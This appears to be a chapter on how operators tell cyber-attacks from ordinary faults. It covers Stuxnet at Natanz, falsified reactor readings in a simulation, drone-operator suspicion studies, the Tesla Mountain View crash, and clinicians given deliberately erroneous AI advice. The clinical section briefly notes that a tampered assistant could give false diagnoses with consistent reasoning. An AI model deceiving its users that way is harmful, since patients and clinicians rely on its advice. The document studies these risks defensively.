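A ship's officer who doubts the satellite position can check it against a lighthouse, but plant controllers and drone pilots learn most of what they know about their machines through a control system. An attacker inside that system can change both what the machine does and what the displays show.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010. Its likely target was the plant at Natanz, Iran, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran the centrifuges, apparently to damage them while hiding the cause.

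### A plant where centrifuges often broke

Natanz used an old centrifuge design, the IR-1, that Iran never managed to run reliably. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that Iran tolerated constant breakage because it could make centrifuges faster than they failed. When vibration showed that a centrifuge was in trouble, valves isolated it, and staff could replace it while the others kept running. The control-room screens showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Official press photographs from 2008 show a screen with two grey dots.

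*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, as saying that failures could reach 10% a year. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, so at that rate more than two would have broken per day on average. One more failure would have given operators little reason to suspect sabotage.

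Langner found that only the earlier of Stuxnet's two versions replayed normal readings during its attack, though people often say this of Stuxnet in general. That version, which somebody uploaded to a virus-checking website in 2007, trapped gas inside the centrifuges so that the pressure rose. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then fed them to the normal control program in a loop. The screens and the automatic alarms therefore received readings from before the attack. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. If so, an engineer who checked the pressure with accurate instruments when a rotor broke could have found it normal.

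The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors, which normally turn 63,000 times a minute. It ordered them up to 84,600 for 15 minutes, then about a month later ordered them almost to a stop and back up again over 50 minutes. This version suspended the normal control program rather than replaying anything. That program also updates the stored speed readings, so any screen that used them would have kept showing the old speed. Rotor speed is supposed to stay constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. Langner is not sure that Natanz displayed the speeds at all.

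The later version left more for staff to notice. The protection system still worked, so they would have seen broken centrifuges drop out, perhaps many at once. Anyone who took off their ear protection in the hall could also have heard 164 or more machines slow down and speed up. An engineer who examined the controller with its programming software could have found that the normal program had stopped for up to an hour, but would have needed a reason to examine it.

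### What is documented and what is inferred

IAEA reports show that Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around this time, and Albright and colleagues infer that they had broken. At a breakage rate of 10% a year, the whole plant would have lost only about 220 in three months.

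A jump like that suggests that many of the failures had a common cause, which could have been a bad batch of parts or a mistake in assembly. Albright and colleagues considered both, but doubted that poor manufacture could explain why the centrifuges had run for months before failing. They noted that Stuxnet's code contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the figure a government official had given them for the IR-1. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but could not confirm that Natanz had the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for. Langner is more cautious and says that the problems in the 2009 reports could have had a completely different cause.

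Much less is known about what the staff believed. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that his people had found a virus and stopped it from doing harm. Days later President Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues say it is unclear when Iran learned that the plant might be under attack. The familiar story that engineers spent months blaming poor parts or workmanship is therefore an inference from what they would have been able to see during the attack. It is plausible, since both had caused problems before.

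Maintenance records can also obscure the cause of a failure. The engineer Joe Weiss argues in Control Global's *Identifying control system cyber incidents requires expertise not readily available* (2024) that plants still record many control-system incidents as mechanical or electrical failures. He searched nuclear plant reports for pressure sensors that had lost their internal oil and, by his own reading, found more than 200 cases. None of the reports mentioned oil loss, because the reporting system had no category for it. The oil loss came from a manufacturing flaw, not an attack, but a technician who can only choose between "worn bearing" and "cracked rotor" will likewise record a sabotaged centrifuge as one or the other.

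### A reactor crew with false readings

*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a pilot experiment that aimed to observe directly what a crew does with falsified instruments. It took place in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. Two licensed operators formed the crew. One chose the procedures and read out instructions, and the other checked the plant and carried them out. According to slides of the same title by Adams (2019), the two had 60 years of experience between them and completed ten scenarios over three days.

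The researchers compared six scenarios in which the water that cools the reactor core leaked. In three, two valves opened and let the water into pipes that could not withstand its pressure. In the other three, a relief valve stuck open. For each kind of leak, the crew had true readings in one scenario and falsely normal readings in two. The researchers also included other malfunctions with true readings so that the crew would not learn to expect a leak.

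The core had enough cooling every time, partly because the plant's automatic safety systems sometimes acted before the operator did. The researchers had expected false readings to increase the operators' workload and lower their ratings of their own performance, but found no statistically significant difference in either.

The lack of a difference is weak evidence because only two people took part, and the order of the scenarios makes it weaker. The crew had both leaks with true readings on the first day of testing, when they were still having trouble finding the right panels. This is probably why, for the leak through the two valves, they rated the scenario with true readings as more demanding than the scenarios with false ones.

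The crew partly recognised the deception. Before the researchers explained the study's purpose, the crew said something was wrong with the indicators in a few scenarios, and joked about one that "it could be a cyber-attack". After the explanation, they said they had wondered about manipulated readings during a few scenarios, though by then they knew the readings had been falsified. One scenario had reminded them of Three Mile Island, the 1979 US reactor accident on which the researchers had based the relief-valve leak. In that accident, an indicator light that nobody had tampered with misled operators about a stuck valve.

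The crew had both an innocent and a malicious explanation in mind, but they never had to choose between them. Adams and colleagues mixed falsified readings with ordinary malfunctions, which few other experiments have done. But their interviews covered events, cues and decisions, so they have no count of correct and incorrect diagnoses.

The operators also said that diagnosis is not really their job. They follow procedures until the plant is stable, and an incident team works out the cause afterwards. They tried to diagnose each problem on the first day of testing, then went back to following procedures because that was more realistic. A procedure that fits the plant's actual condition should work whatever the cause, like the cutout switches on the 737 MAX.

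But the crew said they relied on alarms and key indicators to identify the problem. An attacker who falsified the right ones could lead a crew to choose the wrong procedure and carry it out correctly. Adams's slides list this as something to test next.

A real crew would have more help than these two did. They said that five people would normally be on duty, and they wanted an experimenter to play a colleague out in the plant and report what was happening. Such a colleague could read a local gauge whose reading does not pass through the falsified display. A newer study, *Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment in cyber-socio-technical systems* (Simone, Bortolini and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to this. It put expert and novice operators in an experimental oil and gas plant under simulated cyber-attacks, where they could read sensors directly and adjust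 equipment by hand. It measured how the operators' behaviour affected the plant's performance rather than whether they could name the cause.

### What suspicion consists of

The reactor crew noticed a contradiction, looked for explanations and at least mentioned an attacker. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, reviewed research from psychology, communication, marketing and other fields, and defined **state suspicion** as three things happening at once:

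- uncertainty;
- more thinking than usual, such as coming up with other explanations for something that does not fit;
- a perception that someone may intend harm.

A mechanic tracing a rattle is uncertain of the cause and thinking about it, but isn't suspicious because he perceives no harmful intent. A pilot who is sure an enemy is jamming the GPS perceives harmful intent but is no longer uncertain, so she isn't suspicious either. Suspicion also differs from distrust, since people can distrust a system they have stopped wondering about. Bobko and colleagues suggest that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it.

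The cases suggest what might raise or lower each part of suspicion. Uncertainty rises when two instruments disagree and falls when a third resolves the disagreement. At Natanz, the replayed readings would have kept uncertainty low by removing the disagreement. Searching for explanations takes time and attention, and a crew busy with an emergency procedure has little of either. The idea that someone intends harm can come from outside, as it did when a controller warned pilots approaching Munich of a cyber-attack. These cases are only illustrations, because researchers have mostly measured suspicion as a whole rather than each part separately.

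*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) summarises several such studies for the US Air Force. In one, people watched videos of students who might have cheated on a task, then discussed them in groups. They were more suspicious after the discussion, especially if the group included someone the researchers had told to voice suspicion. The effects were large. Discussion might therefore make a control-room crew more suspicious too, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

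Another study measured suspicion over time in 370 people. In its preliminary results, suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell. The researcher had predicted this, reasoning that suspicion takes mental effort, which people can't keep up for long. If that also holds for operators, they may tire and stop searching before they have found the cause.

### Officers, a ground vehicle and an unreliable alarm

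Gay, Horowitz and colleagues applied this theory to operators of an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated aid called Sentinel monitored the vehicle for cyber-attacks and alerted the operator. The researchers treated the operator and Sentinel as a team, and made Sentinel wrong some of the time.

*Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017), an early report, describes simulations in which Air Force personnel faced both correctly detected attacks and false alarms. Sentinel's alerts did not make operators suspicious by themselves, but they could prompt operators to look for more information, and in some situations what happened next made them more suspicious. More suspicious operators tended to respond worse.

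*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives the fuller account. In this experiment, 32 air-force officers carried out eight missions. The researchers measured the officers' suspicion and the team's performance, which they judged by how desirable the officers' decisions were and how long they took to respond. Performance was significantly lower when suspicion was higher. An attack together with an alert made officers more suspicious, but an alert without an attack did not.

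In missions with a false alarm, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. The officers did worse when Sentinel gave no warning of an attack. In those missions, 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and the researchers judged that 21.9% showed over-reliance. The officers also became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer, and their decisions varied much more.

These percentages match 61, 11 and 14 responses out of 64, the total if 32 officers each had two missions of each kind. Another two missions with a detected attack and two with neither an attack nor an alert would account for all eight missions.

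The officers resisted false alarms better than the Munich pilots, three of whom turned at the wrong point after a false warning. One likely reason is that the officers could check whether the vehicle was behaving normally, while the pilots could not tell from their warning which system was in doubt.

But if those were the eight missions, none included an ordinary fault, so an officer could get every mission right by judging only whether something was wrong with the vehicle, without considering the cause. These missions compare attacks with a healthy vehicle, whereas the first chapter's table of hits and false alarms compares attacks with ordinary failures. The experiment shows how well officers compensate for an unreliable detector, but not whether they can tell a compromised vehicle from a broken one.

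### Why suspicion and poor performance can go together

The negative relationship between suspicion and performance may be due to differences in how difficult the missions were. A missed attack is harder to deal with than a false alarm, and it also makes people more suspicious. Difficult missions could therefore produce both high suspicion and poor results, even if suspicion helped. The relationship alone doesn't show that suspicion makes operators worse or that training should discourage it.

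These invented scores for two officers show how.

| Mission | Officer | Suspicion (1 to 7) | Performance (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | A | 1 | 90 |
| False alarm | B | 2 | 92 |
| Missed attack | A | 5 | 55 |
| Missed attack | B | 6 | 65 |

Officer B is more suspicious than officer A in both missions and performs better in both, yet the correlation between suspicion and performance across the four results is about −0.9. Researchers have to compare officers facing the same kind of mission to find out whether suspicion hurts performance.

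Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an officer struggling with a vehicle may start to suspect that someone is interfering with it.

The scoring also matters, because slow responses counted against the team and suspicion, by definition, involves extra thinking, which takes time. An officer who spent a minute confirming an attack before deciding correctly would score lower than one who guessed right at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2017 paper found a negative correlation between suspicion and a score for response quality.

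It is also unclear how suspicion relates to response time. Gay's dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between the two. Taken literally, this means more suspicious officers responded faster, which is hard to reconcile with the slow responses to missed attacks. The findings would be consistent if higher response-time scores meant quicker responses.

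The same experiment provides the best evidence that suspicion is useful. In about a fifth of responses to missed attacks, officers relied too much on the automation. Those officers probably needed to be more suspicious, or to become suspicious sooner. Gay and colleagues do not recommend eliminating suspicion. They note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems, and they want alerts that help operators move quickly through suspicion to the best decision.

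A better test would change suspicion directly, by giving a random half of the officers a reason to expect interference and comparing the two halves on the same missions. The Munich experiment included a test of this kind, using a cyber-attack warning, but the warning's effects were not statistically significant.

### The price of checking a drone

The same research group then planned an experiment with drones, where delay is clearly harmful. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario in which a pilot searches enemy territory for wounded troops using small aircraft that can fly for up to an hour. Hidden malware changes an aircraft's waypoints, and a second attack may alter the pilot's display so that the aircraft appears to be on course.

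Suppose a thorough check takes 6 minutes of a 60-minute flight, and an undetected attack would waste 40. If the check always finds the attack in time, it saves more than it costs when

p × 40 > 6, that is, when p > 15%,

where p is the probability of an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why constant thorough checking is a bad policy. Before any sign of trouble, p is probably far below 15%, and five such checks would use up half the flight. A 10-second look at whether the camera shows the expected terrain is different. It would be worth doing at any probability above about 0.4%, if it were equally good at finding the attack.

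This suggests how pilots can follow the advice in the project's later report, SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), to maintain an appropriate level of suspicion even when no alert has sounded. They can make easy checks throughout the flight and save more demanding ones for when something does not fit.

Of the 12 planned drone scenarios, three have a detected attack, three a missed attack, three a false alarm and three neither an attack nor an alert. Sentinel runs on a computer separate from the ground control system, so an attack on the pilot's display would not necessarily affect it. But it estimates the likelihood of an attack from data the aircraft sends back. If an attacker falsified those data on board, Sentinel and the pilot could both be wrong.

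*Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020) compared how well aviators, video-game players and people who did not play games handled cyber events while each controlled several simulated drones through the same interface. The aviators and gamers performed about equally well, and the non-gamers did worse. All three groups took significantly longer to respond to cyber events, and their level of involvement in the task affected how accurately they responded.

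Participants may have taken longer because they were searching for an explanation, as the theory of suspicion predicts, or because the signs of a cyber event were harder to see. Stutts calls for more research on how to signal such events to operators. The results concern speed and accuracy, and do not show whether participants could tell a cyber event from an ordinary fault.

The 12 scenarios that Kim and colleagues planned do not include an ordinary fault either, though the recovery options they list would suit one. A pilot whose aircraft leaves its route can reset the navigation software and upload the original flight plan. This should put the aircraft back on course if somebody has altered the route, at least until the malicious software changes it again, but not if the compass has failed. A scenario with a failed compass would show whether pilots use the result of a repair to tell an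 attack from a fault.

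## Driver assistance that steers wrongly without warning

A driver whose car steers out of its lane has only seconds to react, whereas a drone pilot may have minutes to reload a flight plan and see whether it helps. Many cars can steer and control their own speed on a motorway, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over whenever the system gets something wrong. This is partial automation, or Level 2 on the car industry's scale from 0 to 5.

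### A wrong turn on the way to work

On 23 March 2018, an Apple software engineer was driving a Tesla Model X to work through Mountain View, California, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car steered itself out of its lane and hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. The driver died in hospital.

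At that point an exit lane splits off to the left of his lane. A paved triangle called a gore, which traffic is not supposed to enter, separates the two lanes. The barrier stands at the far end of the gore.

The driver knew that Autopilot had trouble there. His family and a friend told investigators that the system had steered left into the gore many times. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

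The car's records support this. Investigators examined 15 days of data from his morning drives and found two similar events, one on 27 February and one on the day of the text. Each time Autopilot steered left, and he steered back within two seconds. The data did not include GPS positions, so the investigators inferred the location from his routine.

### How the car followed the lines

Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, uses a camera to find the lane markings and normally keeps the car in the middle of the lane. The line between the driver's lane and the gore had faded over the first half of the gore, while the line on the gore's far side was clearer. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably lost track of the lane briefly, or picked out the stronger line on the far side, or both. If it treated the far line as the left edge of the driver's lane, it would have placed the middle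 of the lane farther left, in the gore.

Autosteer turned left about 5.9 seconds before the impact. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore area and no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph that the driver had set earlier. It was applying an old instruction in a new situation, as an airliner does when it changes modes by itself. The collision-warning system, which Tesla had designed to detect vehicles, gave no alert for the barrier. The driver did not brake or steer.

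The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car turned. The sun was low and close to the centre of the camera's view, but investigators who drove the route four days later could still see the lines clearly. The Board blamed limitations in the software that processed the camera images, which makes this a competence error. Crash and fire damage kept investigators from fully examining the steering and brakes, so the conclusion rests mainly on the car's records and the state of the road.

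### Why it could look like a defect

A car that steers towards a barrier on some mornings but not others behaves much like one with a loose connection. Its owner might reasonably take it to a garage, where a technician might find nothing wrong.

If the car steered wrongly on 2 of every 15 mornings, as in the data the investigators examined, a technician who drove past the gore once in the same conditions would have had a 13% chance of seeing it. Five passes would have raised the chance to about 50%. The true rate may have been higher, since the family described many more events. But a test drive on other roads could have missed the problem entirely.

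While Tesla's service centre had the car from 6 to 12 March, its staff wrote that they were "unable to duplicate concern at this time" about a navigation problem that had stopped the cruise control from working. In the service entries that the NTSB describes, they did not mention the steering. The car received new software during the visit, but one of the two recorded events came before the update and the other after it, so the update had not cured the problem.

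The trouble kept happening in the same place, which was the best clue to its cause. A failing camera or steering motor should cause trouble on other roads too, whereas a competence error can depend on the lane markings at one spot. The junction seems to have been difficult for human drivers as well. Vehicles had damaged the crash cushion in front of the barrier at least 12 times since 2006, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in the district. The cushion was still crushed from a collision 11 days earlier, and the Board thought the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if someone had repaired it.

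He could have protected himself without knowing the cause, because steering by hand past the gore would have worked whether the problem was worn paint, a faulty camera or tampering. Nobody knows why he kept using Autopilot there. Perhaps, after his earlier corrections, he believed he could always catch the error in time.

### Why he did not correct it this time

Phone records suggest that the driver was playing a game on his phone. The game was open on the screen when the car crashed, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play, but investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and attributed his failure to distraction and overreliance on the system.

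The earlier events support the Board's view of the driver's attention. His hands were on the wheel both times, and he corrected the car quickly. In the six seconds before the crash, the car detected no force from his hands.

The Board also criticised how Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention. Autopilot measured force on the steering wheel, which is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking. In those driving conditions, it showed a warning only after three minutes without detecting any force. It had issued alerts earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes.

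Before drivers first used Autosteer, Tesla warned them on screen about the limitation that probably mattered here, advising against using it where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The owner's manual had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features. Yet drivers could turn the system on wherever it detected lane markings, and had to judge at motorway speed whether a line was clear enough for the camera. A line that a person can see easily may still be too faint for the software.

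### Silent failures

In a **silent failure**, the automation stops handling the road correctly but does not alert the driver to take over. It can give that alert only if it detects that something is wrong. Autosteer could display a message that it was unavailable when it received inadequate data from its camera or sensors. If it detected a clear line that was the wrong one, it might not display a warning. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft caused a similar problem because its signal was wrong but looked valid.

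Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, compared silent failures with announced ones. Each of 122 students sat through seven drives in a simulated self-driving car, with their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals. On the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane about six seconds ahead. The car steered round them for 38 students. For another 42, it beeped to signal that they should take over, and for the remaining 42, it carried on towards the roadworks without warning.

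| | Takeover request | Silent failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who crashed | 1 of 42 | 26 of 42 |
| Average first response, leaving out those who crashed | 3.20 seconds | 4.05 seconds |
| Average first response, counting each crash as 5.82 seconds | 3.26 seconds | 5.15 seconds |

The crash counts are a clearer result than the first pair of response times, which make silent failures look less harmful than they were because they leave out the 26 students who responded too late or not at all.

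The students had practised responding to the beep and knew that one might come, so some may have taken silence to mean that the car had detected the roadworks. Drivers who have heard their own car's alerts could make the same assumption. In other ways the experiment was probably easier than real supervision, since the students had no phones to distract them and drove for only about 40 minutes in total.

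A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to react. In January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California. Its collision warning came only about half a second before the impact.

### How the type of failure affected trust

After each drive, Mishler also asked the students how much they trusted the car. In both groups that had to take over, trust rose over the first three drives and fell after the fourth. It then recovered slightly but stayed below the level of the group whose car had made no error. The fall looked larger after the silent failure than after the takeover request, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a further test did not show that the two falls were equal.

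The takeover request reduced trust even though it was a correct warning. Mishler suggests that the students may not have understood why the car was handing over control and may have seen the request as a failure. A message such as "lane markings unclear" might help and, unlike a beep, would give the driver some idea of the cause.

The silent failure in this experiment could count as a competence error or a malfunction. Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems*, describe a car that failed to notice the hazard, which sounds like a competence error. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, summarise the same study and call the failure a system malfunction. The students could not have determined from what they saw which description was right.

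### When someone has altered the road

Security researchers have published demonstrations in which altered road markings made a lane-keeping system steer a car out of its lane. Such an attack is a compromise, even though every part of the car works as built. The car could move the same way as the one in the Mountain View crash, where the NTSB attributed the poor markings to wear. The demonstrations show that such an attack is possible, but not how often anyone tries it on a public road or how an unsuspecting driver would interpret it.

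Simulator studies have looked at more obvious attacks. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022), 38 people in a simulated automated car experienced a ransomware message and a silent failure of the turn signals. Trust fell after both, but more after the ransomware.

The attack was also the failure that was announced to drivers, so its visibility alone could explain the difference. The result therefore does not show that people react more strongly to attacks than to faults. Drivers also learn the cause from a ransomware message, whereas with altered paint they have to work it out. A fairer comparison would include an attack without a warning and a fault with one.

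### What a driver can tell in a few seconds

At Mountain View, the driver had 5.9 seconds between the car's first wrong movement and the impact. If he had taken 4.05 seconds to respond, like the students who avoided the roadworks without a warning, he would have had less than two seconds left to avoid the crash. The situations differ, but in neither does the driver have time to investigate the cause.

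Drivers may respond to the approaching obstacle before they think about the automation at all. Safe-D (2021), a US research programme on transport safety, studied silent failures and found that traditional reaction-time models predicted drivers' responses less well than models based on looming. Looming is the growth of an object in the driver's view as it gets closer. For an object of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, the angle it fills grows at a rate of roughly

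w × v / d².

At a steady speed, halving the distance to an object makes it appear to grow four times as fast. The barrier would therefore have appeared to grow 16 times as fast at 140 feet as at 560 feet, where the car began to turn. But this signal becomes strong only when the driver has little time to use it. At 70 mph, a car covers 140 feet in less than a second and a half.

A driver who notices faded paint in advance has a better chance of correcting a steering error. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, calls a failure predictable if something outside the car suggests it may happen. DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2020), in *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation*, similarly distinguish failures at known system limits from malfunctions. Worn lines are a visible sign of a known limit, but a camera can malfunction even on a perfectly marked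 road.

The table gives the signs one would expect from each cause. These are expectations rather than test results.

| Sign | Worn paint | Failed camera | Altered markings | When a driver could know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car leaves its lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | At once |
| A message says steering is unavailable | Less likely | Likely, if the system detects the fault | Less likely | At once |
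| The lines look faded | Often | Only by chance | Not necessarily | Within seconds |
| The trouble occurs on well-marked roads | Seldom | Likely | Only where someone has altered them | After more driving |
| Similar cars have trouble at the same place | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | After asking other owners |

Of these signs, only the message helps much within seconds. It suggests a camera or sensor problem, though glare or dirt can also trigger a message. Worn and altered road markings are harder to tell apart, even later, because both affect several cars at the same place. If the steering errors start suddenly on a familiar route, alteration is somewhat more likely, but a software update or a road crew's new paint could also be the cause.

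Once the driver has steered back and stopped using the automation on that stretch, who they need to tell depends on the cause. A garage can replace a camera, only the road authority can repaint a line, and the police would need to know about tampering.

### What the records can settle

At Mountain View, the records showed that Autosteer began the left turn, that the driver applied no detectable force to the wheel, and that the navigation fault from the service visit had not returned. They did not show why the software followed that path. To tell a misread line from a failing camera, investigators need to know what the camera recorded and which lines the software identified.

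US rules do not guarantee even basic data on how driving automation was operating. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that there is no requirement to record it, and that there are no performance standards for partial automation or for the systems that monitor drivers. In March 2024, a car using partial automation hit a stopped vehicle in a fatal crash in Philadelphia. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists the lack of federal recording requirements among the issues in that case, along with the limits of driver monitoring and deficiencies in Ford's implementation of its system.

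Manufacturers can add warnings for some failures that would otherwise be silent. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines, or when it detects neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. The NTSB could not say whether this would have prevented the Mountain View crash. To trigger the alert, the software would have had to classify the lane lines at the crash site as unusual, or find no valid lane after it lost track of the vehicle ahead 3.9 seconds before impact.

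Evidence from outside the car can fill some of the gaps. A dashcam in an oncoming vehicle showed the car ahead of the Tesla staying in its lane while the Tesla drove through the gore. Investigators filmed the faded line four days after the crash, before California's transport department repainted it and covered any signs of wear or tampering.

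## Clinicians given wrong AI advice or altered scans

A doctor with a puzzling case can usually look again, order another test or ask a colleague, and so has a better chance of rejecting a machine's mistake than the driver at Mountain View, who had about six seconds to correct his car. To test how well doctors reject such mistakes, several research groups have given them AI advice with known errors. Others have shown radiologists altered or fabricated scans.

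### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. BI-RADS is a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and it guides whether a woman has a biopsy or returns for her next screening. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

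Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The two groups were less than three points apart when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that saw only those cases could hardly have distinguished them by accuracy. The gap grew to about 26 points when the suggestions were wrong, although the very experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong.

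A more recent experiment found that training gave much better protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw only one version.

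| Residents | Right next step, sensible estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In cancer cases, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was sensible and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong.

The advanced residents may have done better than Dratsch's experts because they had an easier task. The written findings were accurate, so a resident who knew the guidelines could work out the answer and see that the percentage didn't fit. A radiologist reading a mammogram must first decide what a faint shadow is, and an AI suggestion could influence that judgement too.

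The early-stage residents' median confidence in the estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was sensible and 3 when it was wrong, while the advanced residents' confidence dropped from 5 to 1. The early-stage residents evidently didn't doubt the wrong estimate enough to go with the written findings instead.

Both experiments compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gap in results includes both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) says the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

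A radiologist who reacted to the mammogram experiment by disregarding every AI suggestion might miss cancers that AI support would have helped find. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

### Whether explanations protect

One proposed safeguard is to have the system explain its advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following the wrong advice.

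Such explanations typically highlight the part of an image that influenced the model most. The highlight shows the clinician where to look, but not what the model identified the area as or why that supports the diagnosis. A clinician who sees colour over the correct part of the lung could easily take it as confirmation.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. When the model instead listed several possible diagnoses, the radiologists were more likely to follow incorrect advice. One likely reason is that step-by-step reasoning includes claims about the scan, such as that a mass has a smooth edge, which a radiologist can check against the image.

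Checking the assistant's reasoning can expose an ordinary error, because the faulty step may be visible. But someone who has tampered with an assistant to produce a false diagnosis can also make it give matching reasons. The radiologist would then have to find a false statement about the image, because the steps might follow logically from one another.

### Doctors trained to question ChatGPT

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues tested whether training helps doctors resist wrong advice from a language model. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

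*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, along with the usual references. The researchers gave 22 physicians unmodified advice and gave the other 22 advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to open the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

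Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

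The averages include cases with good advice, so they probably understate how much a wrong answer hurt the performance of physicians who read it. As a rough estimate, if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases, twice the average. If three in ten physicians also ignored ChatGPT on those cases and lost nothing, the rest lost about 40 points.

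The talk summary *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the drop as 14 points relative to unassisted physicians, but the preprint's comparison group could consult ChatGPT's unmodified advice. A physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely might also have scored below that group by missing out on good advice. The trial clearly shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how much worse they do than with no advice.

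The study also had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. Without the training, the effect may have been larger. But the training clearly didn't fully protect these physicians from wrong advice, even though they could use ordinary references and didn't have to consult ChatGPT.

### A traffic light for each answer

Qazi's group then tried warning physicians about doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomised 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the same wrong advice, but only one group also received a warning.

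At the top of the advice panel, the warning showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. Below that, it marked each recommendation with a percentage and a coloured light.

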